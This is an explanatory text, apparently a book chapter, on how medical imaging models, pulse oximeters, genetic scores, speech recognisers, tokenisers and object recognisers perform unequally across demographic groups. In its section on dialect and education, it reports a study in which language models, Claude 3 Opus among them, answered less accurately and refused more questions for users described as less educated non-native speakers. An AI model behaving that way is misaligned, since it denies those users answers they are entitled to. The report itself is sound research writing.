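Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the experiment could not support this explanation. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so any label bias affected both. A model that copied the doctors' mistakes would therefore look fairer than one that avoided them.

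The labels were also doubtful because a program had extracted them from radiologists' written reports. When researchers checked part of the Stanford collection against radiologists' annotations, the "no finding" label scored only 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Bernhardt and colleagues offered a simpler explanation: the groups differ in age and in how common disease is. In the Stanford collection, 9% of images of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% for those under 40. A network that can estimate age from an X-ray will use this difference. If an ambiguous image is of a kind five times as common among healthy people as among ill people, Bayes' rule gives a 33% chance that the patient is healthy in the older group and a 57% chance in the younger. With a single threshold at 50%, the model clears the younger woman and flags the older one, although their X-rays are equally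 ambiguous and no label is wrong.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested this explanation. They trained networks on the Boston and Stanford collections and used the same threshold for all patients. Then they resampled the test images so that the racial groups had equal weight, similar ages and the same rate of disease. The table shows the results before and after resampling.

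| Result | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients wrongly cleared, Boston | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Ill patients wrongly cleared, Stanford | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| Fluid around the lungs detected, Boston | 84% → 85% | 84% → 82% | 79% → 80% |
| Fluid around the lungs detected, Stanford | 77% → 78% | 78% → 80% | 71% → 72% |

Most of the gap in how often patients were wrongly cleared disappeared, which supports Bernhardt and colleagues. The gap in detecting fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) hardly changed, so age and disease rates do not explain all of the gaps. When Glocker and colleagues tested each network on the other hospital's images, the gaps stayed much the same, which also suggests that they came more from the test patients than from anything a network had learned at one hospital.

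The gap can still do harm. The resampled test gives every group the same ages and illnesses, which a hospital's actual patients may not share. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a higher rate of missed disease puts a group at a disadvantage even if lower prevalence is the reason. The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is prevalence, a developer can reweight the training data or adjust thresholds, but if doctors missed the disease in the first place, someone has to relabel the images. The images may well need relabeling anyway, since *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) also found widespread errors in these collections.

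### Models that learn from images and reports

Newer models learn by matching X-rays to radiologists' reports, without a separate label for each disease. The reports could contain the same biases as those labels, because they come from the same doctors. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

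On 666 images from Stanford, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, but its rate of missed disease varied more between groups than theirs did, particularly between White men and Black women. The sample probably included few Black patients. They appear in only about 5% of the full Stanford collection, which would correspond to about 36 of the 666 images. On the much larger Boston collection, CheXzero wrongly cleared ill women aged 18 to 40 more often than ill women over 80, by around 20 percentage points.

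The gaps also appeared in the Spanish collection, where the researchers examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. The rate of missed cases differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and between the youngest adults and the over-80s by more than 20 points for 45. Some of the extreme figures are probably due to chance. The largest gap between the sexes, 24 points, was for a finding with 102 images, and the age gap for breathing tubes in the neck was 100 points, which would be surprising unless one of the age groups was very small.

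### A model made fair at one hospital

A hospital that finds such a gap can try to remove it during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied whether the improvement lasts when the model is used at another hospital. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, combining four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods and a range of settings. They then tested the networks on other X-ray collections, including those from Spain and Vietnam.

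At the original hospital, ordinary training left a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults in how often the networks missed an enlarged heart. The best methods for reducing such gaps nearly eliminated it, with little loss of overall accuracy. However, for the "no finding" label, the networks with the smallest gaps in error rates tended to have the largest gaps in calibration.

The networks that were most accurate in Boston were generally the most accurate at other hospitals too, but the fairest networks in Boston were often not the fairest elsewhere. The researchers calculated the correlation between a network's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere for each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping. The correlation was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, so a hospital could have chosen a fair network from the Boston results alone.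 It was −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung with patients grouped by both sex and race, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were only weakly positive.

A likely reason is that each correction suits the local relation between group and disease. If older patients at one hospital have far more heart disease than younger ones, a network can learn to offset that difference, but the same offset may be wrong where the difference is smaller. In the same study, the networks whose internal representations contained the least demographic information were often the fairest in new settings, which fits this explanation.

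Methods for reducing performance gaps between groups need some data from every group. In *How machine learning models can amplify inequities in medical diagnosis and treatment*, Nadis describes an experiment in which researchers tried 20 algorithms on a dozen datasets. None of the algorithms improved results for groups missing from the training data. A hospital that buys a model therefore needs to measure the gaps among its own patients, even if the developer has already removed such gaps elsewhere.

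### Predictions from patient records

The performance of models that use medical records instead of images also varies between patient groups. Besides the intensive care model described earlier, Roller and colleagues tested two models built on German data. One predicts whether a transplanted kidney will fail within 360 days. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.55 overall. The figure was 0.61 for men and 0.49 for women, and 0.70 for kidneys from living donors and 0.53 for those from deceased donors.

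Failure was not rarer in the groups with lower scores. It followed 6.8% of the women's test records and 6.2% of the men's, and it was also more common with kidneys from dead donors. Roller and colleagues suggest that the lower scores are partly due to measurement. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and the estimate is less reliable for frail people with little muscle. They also point to the larger number of men in the data. The 43,945 test records came from only 297 patients, so the gaps are less certain than the number of records might suggest.

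The other model sorts emergency patients by urgency from ambulance notes. It identified 86% of the most urgent cases overall, 78% among children and 67% among patients whose age was missing. The last two figures are based on 18 and 6 patients. A manual check found that about 30% of the urgency labels were wrong, so even the overall figure is doubtful.

Small numbers also affect the intensive care result. Of the 270 Black patients in that test, 24 died, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's score ran from 0.23 to 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.67 for White patients. Roller and colleagues want each model to come with something like the leaflet in a box of medicine, listing its performance for each group and the groups missing from its training data. They do not conclude that hospitals should reject every model with unequal results.

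### Pulse oximeters

A sensor can be less accurate for one group before any model is involved. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light into a finger and compares how much of each gets through. Blood rich in oxygen absorbs the two in a different ratio from blood low in oxygen. The device converts the ratio to an oxygen level with a curve that the manufacturer fitted to readings from volunteers. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, so a curve fitted mostly to people with light skin can give readings that are too high for people with dark skin.

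*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared 10,789 oximeter readings from a Michigan hospital with blood samples taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which would usually reassure a doctor, the blood sample showed a dangerously low oxygen level, under 88%, in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients.

The error in the readings carries over to models that use them. Suppose a developer trains a model to estimate the risk of dangerously low oxygen from the reading alone, in a population that is 10% Black and 90% White. For readings in this range, the true risk is 11.7% for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients, so the best single estimate is 0.1 × 11.7% + 0.9 × 3.6%, or about 4.4%. That is a little too high for White patients and well under half the true risk for Black patients. The measurement bias in the input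 has produced aggregation bias, because the same reading corresponds to different risks in the two groups.

The fault is harder to detect if the labels also come from the oximeter. A model that predicts whether the reading will fall below 88% can be accurate for everyone when compared with later readings, yet miss Black patients whose true blood oxygen is already below 88%. As with the health programme that used cost to measure need, the error shows only when checked against a better measurement.

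US regulators have concentrated on the sensor. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to test an oximeter on at least ten people, including at least two people with dark skin or 15% of the group. A test with only two dark-skinned people can hardly detect a difference in accuracy between skin tones. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance that would raise the minimum to 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. The draft covers oximeters sold for medical use, but not machine learning models that already rely on readings from older devices.

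### Genetic risk scores

A polygenic score estimates a person's inherited risk of a disease, or a trait such as height, from many places in the genome where people's DNA differs. At each place a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a particular variant. The score multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × copies of variant 1) + (weight 2 × copies of variant 2) + …

Researchers estimate the weights from studies of hundreds of thousands of people, most of them of European ancestry. The resulting scores work less well for people of other ancestries, for several reasons.

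1. **Most of the variants are markers.** A marker does not affect the trait itself but tends to be inherited together with a nearby variant that does. How closely the two go together depends on a population's history. Suppose that a causal variant accounts for 1% of the variation in a trait everywhere, and that its correlation with the marker is 0.9 in Europeans and 0.3 in another population. The marker then accounts for 0.9² × 1%, or 0.81%, of the variation in Europeans but only 0.09% in the other population.
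2. **Variants differ in frequency.** If a fraction *p* of the copies of a gene in a population carry a variant with effect *b*, the variant contributes 2p(1 − p)b² to the variation in the trait. At a frequency of 40% this is 0.48b², and at 5% it is about 0.10b². A variant that matters a great deal in Europe may therefore matter little elsewhere.
3. **Studies miss variants that are rare in Europeans.** A variant that is common in West Africa but almost absent in Europe will not appear in a European study, however large, so the score gives it no weight.

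The first of these is aggregation bias, and the third is representation bias. Environmental differences can also change how strongly a genetic variant affects a trait.

*Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities* (Martin et al., 2019) compared polygenic risk scores for 17 traits in a British database. The scores were about half as accurate for people of East Asian ancestry as for people of European ancestry, and less than a quarter as accurate for people of African ancestry.

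Polygenic scores become less accurate gradually, as the genetic distance between a patient and the people used to build the score increases. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (Ding et al., 2023) applied scores based on White British people to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. Across 84 traits, average accuracy fell almost in a straight line with genetic distance, with a correlation of −0.95. Even among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower for the most distant tenth than for the closest tenth. Single accuracy figures for "Europeans" and "Africans" therefore hide differences within each group.

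Using data from more populations improves genetic prediction but has not made it equally accurate for all of them. *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score improves risk prediction for coronary artery disease* (Patel et al., 2023) combined studies of people with five kinds of ancestry and produced a score that outperformed earlier ones for African, European, Hispanic and South Asian patients. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) pooled data from 5.4 million people, about a quarter of them of non-European ancestry. The variants it identified accounted for 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only about 10 to 20% among people of other ancestries.

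## Speech, dialects and languages

Most tests of speech recognisers, which turn recordings into text, support the earlier prediction that accuracy for a group depends heavily on training with recordings from that group. Language models have the additional problem that the same sentence takes more computation to process in some languages than in others.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate. An evaluator compares the machine's transcript with a human one and counts the words that the machine replaced (*S*), left out (*D*) or added (*I*). If the human transcript has *N* words,

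word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

The main weakness of word error rate is that it doesn't measure how well a reader would understand the transcript, as an example in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) shows. If someone asks "how do you spell exercise" and the recogniser writes "how do you feel exercise", one word in five is wrong, a rate of 20%. If it writes "how to spell exercise", it has replaced one word and dropped another, so the rate is 40%, although a reader would understand this version better. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words.

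The character error rate applies the same formula to characters, and the two measures can differ widely. In Yoruba, marks on the letters show tone, and one wrong mark makes the whole word count as an error. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) reports a word error rate of 79% and a character error rate of 31% for Yoruba.

### Five commercial recognisers in 2020

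The best-known test of speech recognisers across groups is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020). They tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans. They used 2,141 clips from each group, averaging 17 seconds, and matched them by clip length and the speaker's age and sex.

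The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest rates (27% for Black speakers and 15% for White speakers), and Apple's had the highest (45% and 23%). Black men had a higher rate (41%) than Black women (30%). Transcripts were unusable, with an error rate above 50%, for 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips of White speakers.

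Speech recognisers of this kind had two main parts, an acoustic model that linked sounds to possible words and a language model that estimated which word sequences were likely. Koenecke and colleagues looked in both for the cause of the unequal performance.

The researchers first checked whether the systems lacked words that Black speakers used. Google's system could produce at least 98.7% of the words that the Black speakers used and 98.6% of those that the White speakers used, so missing words could not explain the gap. The researchers then tested how predictable the speakers' sentences were. They had no access to the companies' language models, so they used three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2. GPT-2's perplexity (lower means more predictable) was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for White speakers, so the Black speakers' sentences should, if anything, have been easier to transcribe.

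Finally, Koenecke and colleagues compared 206 matched phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and White speakers of the same sex and similar age had both said. Since the words were identical, only the sound could differ. The error rate, averaged over the five systems, was 19% for Black speakers and 10% for White speakers. They concluded that the acoustic models caused most of the gap, probably because the companies had trained them on too little speech from Black people.

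The recordings differed in more than dialect, however. The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the White speakers in California, and the interviewers in one Black community, Princeville in North Carolina, had used cassette tape. Princeville also had the highest median error rate, 38%, so poor audio may explain some of the errors. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because the error rate also differed between two places with digital recordings. It was 31% in Washington, DC, and 20% in Rochester, New York, where the speakers used about half as many features of African American English per word.

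*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of consistent quality from 16 people in the Pacific Northwest, who all read words from the same list. Across four commercial speech recognition systems tested in 2022, the average error rate was 20% for African American speakers, 15% for White speakers, 23% for Mexican American speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama Nation. With four speakers in each group, one unusual voice could change these figures noticeably.

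### Sound and grammar

Koenecke and colleagues found no overall fault in the language models, but the models can still handle particular constructions poorly. African American English allows a speaker to leave out "is" or "are", as in "he a pastor". GPT-2's perplexity for that phrase was 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". This difference did not show in the overall average, partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words, which made their speech easier to predict.

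Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested five speech recognisers on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. They compared the effect of a missing verb with that of a dropped final consonant, as when "test" is pronounced "tes". The missing verb did more to raise the error rate of the whole utterance, while the dropped consonant mainly affected the word that contained it. When an utterance had both features, their effects added up without noticeably worsening each other.

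Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. The study had no White comparison group, so it cannot show whether the racial gap has narrowed since 2020. Mojarad and Tang cite two evaluations from 2024 in which newer recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper, still performed unevenly for speakers of African American English.

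Developers can narrow the gap with suitable data. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), researchers used a dialect classifier to select recordings for fine-tuning. This reduced the error rate for African American English by 7.7% and its relative disadvantage by 38.9%, which fits the view that too little training data caused much of the gap. However, Mojarad and Tang cite work on Irish in which a recogniser trained on a balanced mixture of dialects was still more accurate for some than for others.

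### Have the gaps between accents closed?

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, looked for a trend across accents of English. They tested 16 speech recognisers, released between October 2021 and November 2025, on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard accent, either American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish speakers to 26 for Vietnamese speakers.

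The gap shrank significantly in two of the eight sets and showed no reliable trend in the other six. In one of the two, the recogniser that did best on Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which compared Irish with southern British speakers, the gap had narrowed for years but widened with the latest releases, and the newest recogniser's gap was back at the four-year average.

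Some newer speech recognisers were far worse than older ones for particular accents. Meta's MMS, released in 2023, covers more than 1,100 languages, but on one set of English sentences its error rate for speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, was 65 percentage points higher than that of the version of Whisper released before it. The increase was much smaller for American speakers.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer systems because they come from different organisations with different aims, and a customer whose accent MMS handles badly can keep using Whisper. But customers can choose well only if they have results for each accent, and developers seldom provide them. In the developers' own reports on these recognisers, only 12 of 61 evaluations considered accent diversity at all.

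### Impaired speech

Conditions such as cerebral palsy and Parkinson's disease can make speech slurred, quiet or irregular. People who have difficulty using a keyboard may depend on speech recognition, but it works worst for some of them. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites earlier studies in which word error rates often exceeded 30% for moderate impairment and 60% for severe impairment.

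Speech recognition has improved more slowly for people with impaired speech than for others. Zheng and colleagues report that between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell to a third of their 2008 level for people with dysarthria (difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech) and to a fifth for people without it. They blame a shortage of data. The largest public English collection suitable for standard tests in that period had 22 hours of speech from 16 people.

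The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, has recorded hundreds of people with five conditions that can affect speech. In its 2025 competition, teams could use about 330 hours of these recordings to improve existing speech recognisers. The best entry had a word error rate of 8.1%, compared with 17.8% for Whisper large-v2 without further training. The newer Whisper large-v3 did worse, at 22.8%.

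The second competition shows more clearly who benefits. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) describe their company's entry, a public Nvidia recogniser that they fine-tuned on about 950 hours of impaired speech. They grouped 124 new speakers by how many errors Whisper made on their speech. The table gives character error rates for sentences not in the training data.

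| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Speakers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

Accuracy improved most for the speakers with the most errors and did not fall for any group. The gap between the top and bottom rows fell from about 50 points to 29. However, 30.6% of the characters are still wrong for the last group, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether such transcripts are useful in practice.

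They also found that testing a recogniser on sentences from its training data can make it look much better than it is. For new speakers, the character error rate was 2.6% on sentences that other people had read in the training data and 6.4% on new ones. Fine-tuning had taught the recogniser those particular sentences, since the original recogniser had done worse on them than on the new ones. Learning particular sentences helps with common commands but much less with free conversation.

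### Recognisers for more than a thousand languages

Whisper covers 99 languages. Meta's Omnilingual, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025, *Omnilingual ASR*). More than 500 of these had never had a speech recogniser. On 81 languages that both systems cover, Omnilingual's largest version had an average character error rate of 5.6%, against 22.6% for Whisper, and it did better on 65 of them.

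Keren and colleagues count a character error rate below about 10% as reasonable quality. Omnilingual reached that level in 78% of the 1,570 languages in one of their evaluations. Another evaluation shows how much the result depends on the amount of transcribed speech available for training:

| Transcribed speech in the training data | Languages | Languages with an error rate under 10% |
|---|---|---|
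| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 (36%) |

Collecting ten hours of data is a relatively small effort that could make a large difference for many languages. Speakers of a language outside the training data can also supply a few transcribed recordings when they use the system. For 32 languages deliberately left out of training, ten such examples gave an average error rate of 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the best model without examples.

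These scores may be too optimistic for everyday conversation, because most of the available recordings for many smaller languages are of people reading religious texts. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested recognisers on unscripted speech in African languages. It compared Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Sahara-v2, which was made for African languages, and a faster but less accurate version of Omnilingual. The table gives word error rates.

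| Language | Omnilingual | Gemini 3 Flash | Sahara-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Kinyarwanda | 10% | 17% | 7% |
| Yoruba | 36% | 30% | 27% |
| Igbo | 46% | 43% | 29% |
| Average of 14 languages | 32% | 32% | 24% |

Speech recognisers often have error rates below 5% on standard English tests. The results for Swahili come close to that, but those for Igbo do not. Sahara-v2's lead calls for some caution because the researchers work for the company that makes it. They also looked for faulty recordings among those their best-performing model handled badly, and discarding such recordings tends to favour that model.

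A few hours of training speech in the target language can matter more than the number of languages a system covers. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) tested recognisers on Bambara, which is spoken mainly in Mali. Five versions of Whisper, which had learned from many other languages, had word error rates between 107% and 123%, while MMS, which had learned from a little Bambara, had a rate of 61%.

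Fine-tuning also helps. In *WAXAL* (2026), it cut Whisper's word error rate in Dagbani, a language of Ghana, from 102% to 60%. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared three fine-tuned models in six languages. Microsoft's Phi-4, which originally supported speech in eight languages, had the lowest character error rate in four of the six, ahead of MMS, which supported 1,100. But error rates still differ between languages after fine-tuning. In *WaxalNet* (2026), the most accurate fine-tuned version of Omnilingual had character error rates ranging from 2.8% in Luganda to 23.5% in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana.

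### Why some languages need more tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. A common English word is usually one token, while a word in a less common language may be five or ten. Companies charge by the token, and a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is also measured in tokens.

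*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build the list of pieces. The list starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. A program then finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds the combined pair to the list as a new piece, and repeats this until the list is full. If the sample is mostly English, English words soon become single pieces, while words from rarer languages remain split into smaller ones.

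The writing system also affects how many tokens a text needs. The standard encoding stores an English letter in one byte and a Hindi letter in three, so a Hindi word needs more merges before it becomes a single token. Ahia and colleagues built tokenisers from equal content in languages with different scripts to separate this effect from that of a shortage of training text. The differences in token counts shrank but did not disappear, even with long lists of tokens.

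ChatGPT's 2023 tokeniser used close to five times as many tokens for most moderately well-resourced Indian languages with their own scripts as for English. Petrov and colleagues (2023), cited in Serval's *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), found ratios of up to 15 for some languages. Serval repeated the comparison with tokenisers widely used in 2026, counting the tokens in professional translations of the same news articles.

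Suppose a report takes 50,000 tokens in English, and a model costs $2 per million tokens and has a context window of 128,000 tokens. The table applies Ahia and colleagues' ratio for Indian languages and Serval's ratios for Hindi. The last column gives the amount of English text with the same content as a full window.

| Tokeniser | Tokens relative to English | Tokens for the report | Cost | Content that fits, in English tokens |
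|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, for English | 1 | 50,000 | $0.10 | 128,000 |
| ChatGPT in 2023 | about 5 | 250,000 | $0.50 | 25,600 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 4.56 | 228,000 | $0.46 | 28,100 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2.63 | 131,500 | $0.26 | 48,700 |
| o200k (OpenAI) | 1.61 | 80,500 | $0.16 | 79,500 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 1.34 | 67,000 | $0.13 | 95,500 |

OpenAI and Google have removed most of the extra cost for Hindi, but Qwen3 users still pay almost as much extra as ChatGPT users did in 2023. With Qwen3 or Llama 3, the report would not fit in the context window. Khmer varies even more, from 2.4 times as many tokens as English with Gemma 3 to 14.3 times as many with Mistral's tokeniser. The median language in Serval's comparison needs 1.7 to 2.2 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokeniser. DeepSeek's tokeniser needs 5% fewer tokens for Chinese than for English.

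Languages written in Latin letters can also need more tokens than English. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, machine-translated 120 short texts about programming and counted tokens with the o200k tokenizer. Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English, and Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with added marks, took 2.37 times as many. The Yoruba figure is less certain because Yoruba speakers had not checked the translations.

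Long conversations can increase the difference in cost between languages. Many applications send the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, and Google doubles the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro's input tokens once a request exceeds 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated a conversation that grew by 5,000 English tokens, or their French equivalent, per turn. The French version crossed that threshold at turn 29 and the English version at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, although French needed only 1.41 times as many tokens.

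Models often do better when the request includes a few solved examples, but a small window leaves less room for them. Ahia and colleagues found that ChatGPT, which then had a window of 4,096 tokens, usually had no room for even one example when summarising news articles in Telugu or Amharic. Today's windows are far larger, so this limit now matters only for much longer texts.

Improving a tokeniser for one language can make it worse for another, because its list of tokens has a fixed length. Serval, who has developed a tokeniser for French, built several tokenisers from equal amounts of text, varying the shares of French and English. Raising the French share from zero to a quarter cut the French ratio from about 1.8 to 1.2. Raising it further to three quarters cut the French token count by only another 2% and increased the English count by 4%. The first examples from a neglected group help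 most, as with the data budgets discussed earlier.

Token counts measure cost, not answer quality. Serval cites a study of 16 African languages in which models were less accurate in languages whose words needed more tokens. The extra tokens may not cause the errors, because a language with little text online is likely to have both a poor tokeniser and a poorly trained model.

### Exams translated from English

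The quickest way to test a language model in another language is to translate an English exam. The questions stay the same, so a lower score in Hindi suggests that the model handles Hindi less well. But the subject matter also stays the same, so a model may answer a Hindi question about US constitutional law with knowledge from English texts.

In *Global MMLU*, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied a popular English exam for language models and found that 28% of the questions required culturally specific knowledge. About 85% of the questions that required geographical knowledge concerned North America or Europe. A model could do well on a translation of this exam and still know very little about daily life in Ethiopia.

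Exams written locally avoid this problem. For *INCLUDE* (2024), Romanou and colleagues collected 197,243 questions from local exams in 44 languages, many of them about regional history, law or culture. But the exams differ in difficulty, so a lower score in one language may mean only that its exam is harder. Translated exams are better for comparing a model's performance across languages, while local exams are better for testing whether it knows what local people need.

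### Dialect, education and non-native English

Language models can also treat users differently when they all write in English. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of imaginary users before factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 tended to answer less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or weak English. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% without a biography.

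Real users rarely introduce themselves this way, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have similar information. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and later models may behave differently.

Software that tries to detect machine-written text can mistake the work of non-native writers for a machine's. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by people for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they mislabelled few essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors treat predictable text as a sign of machine writing, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share mislabelled fell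 to about 12%.

In a later study, *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and did not disadvantage non-native speakers. Bias against non-native speakers is therefore not inevitable, but a detector that works well on essays from one known exam may not work as well on other writing.

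Dialect can also change a model's judgement of the writer. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English without mentioning race. The models, which included GPT-4, matched African American English speakers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 69% of African American English speakers and 62% of standard English speakers. When asked to choose between life imprisonment and death for murder, they chose death for 28% of African American English speakers and 23% of standard English speakers.

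These imaginary trials do not resemble any real use of the models, but similar judgements could affect the screening of job applications. The effect extends beyond American English and the models of 2024. Bui and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* that every model they tested linked German dialects with negative traits and showed the same bias in its decisions. Telling the models that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing them text in that dialect.

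## Income and country

Where people live and how much they earn also affect how well a model works for them. Much of the evidence comes from image recognisers, which name the objects in a photograph.

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) traced the origins of photographs in ImageNet and Open Images, two large collections that developers often use for training. As noted earlier, ImageNet has few images from China or India. In Open Images, 32% of the images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2% from India. The researchers could determine where only about 2 million of the 9 million photographs in Open Images were from, so the true shares may differ.

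They then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to search the web for pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label these pictures "chain mail", a kind of armour. The test may understate the problem, because people found the pictures with search tools that rely partly on image classifiers.

### Household objects in rich and poor homes

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested object recognisers from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and a sixth trained on public data. The test images came from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. Human judges marked a recogniser correct if any of its five best guesses named the object.

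All six recognisers were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. On average, it was about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for photographs from the United States.

The main reason seems to be that one word covers objects that look quite different. For a photograph of soap from a Nepalese household with $288 a month, Microsoft's recogniser returned the labels "food", "cheese", "bread", "cake" and "sandwich". For soap in a British household with $1,890 a month, IBM's labels included "soap dispenser". A stove may be a gas hob in one home and an open fire in another. The surroundings matter too, because if most toothbrushes in a recogniser's training photographs are in bathrooms, it may miss one in a home without a bathroom.

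This is closer to representation bias than to aggregation bias. A single model can learn that a plain bar and a plastic bottle are both soap if its training data contains enough of each. DeVries and colleagues point out that developers usually collect such data by searching the web for English words. The same searches in Hindi return visibly different pictures of weddings, for example.

Part of the measured gap may come from the test's labels. Dollar Street labels some objects by their use, so a photograph labelled "refrigerator" may show pots that a family uses to keep things cool. A recogniser that outputs "pot" has identified the object correctly but may be marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) addresses this by adding two descriptions to each photograph. For example, a photograph of a straw mat labelled "bed" also gets the descriptions "straw mat" and "object used for sleeping",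 so a test could accept any of the three.

### Better benchmark scores and a wider gap

Object recognition models have improved greatly since 2019, but more for some regions than others. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues compared 98 models, from older networks to the best then available, in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023). Each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet was associated with about 1.4 extra points on other standard tests, such as recognising sketches, but only half a point on Dollar Street.

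The accuracy gap between European and African homes on Dollar Street was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. The best version of CLIP, a model that learns by matching images to captions, had a gap of 17 points. Neither larger models nor more training data narrowed the gap. On GeoDE, a second collection of household objects from around the world, the same version of CLIP had a gap of 6.5 points, and better ImageNet scores did not predict a wider or narrower gap.

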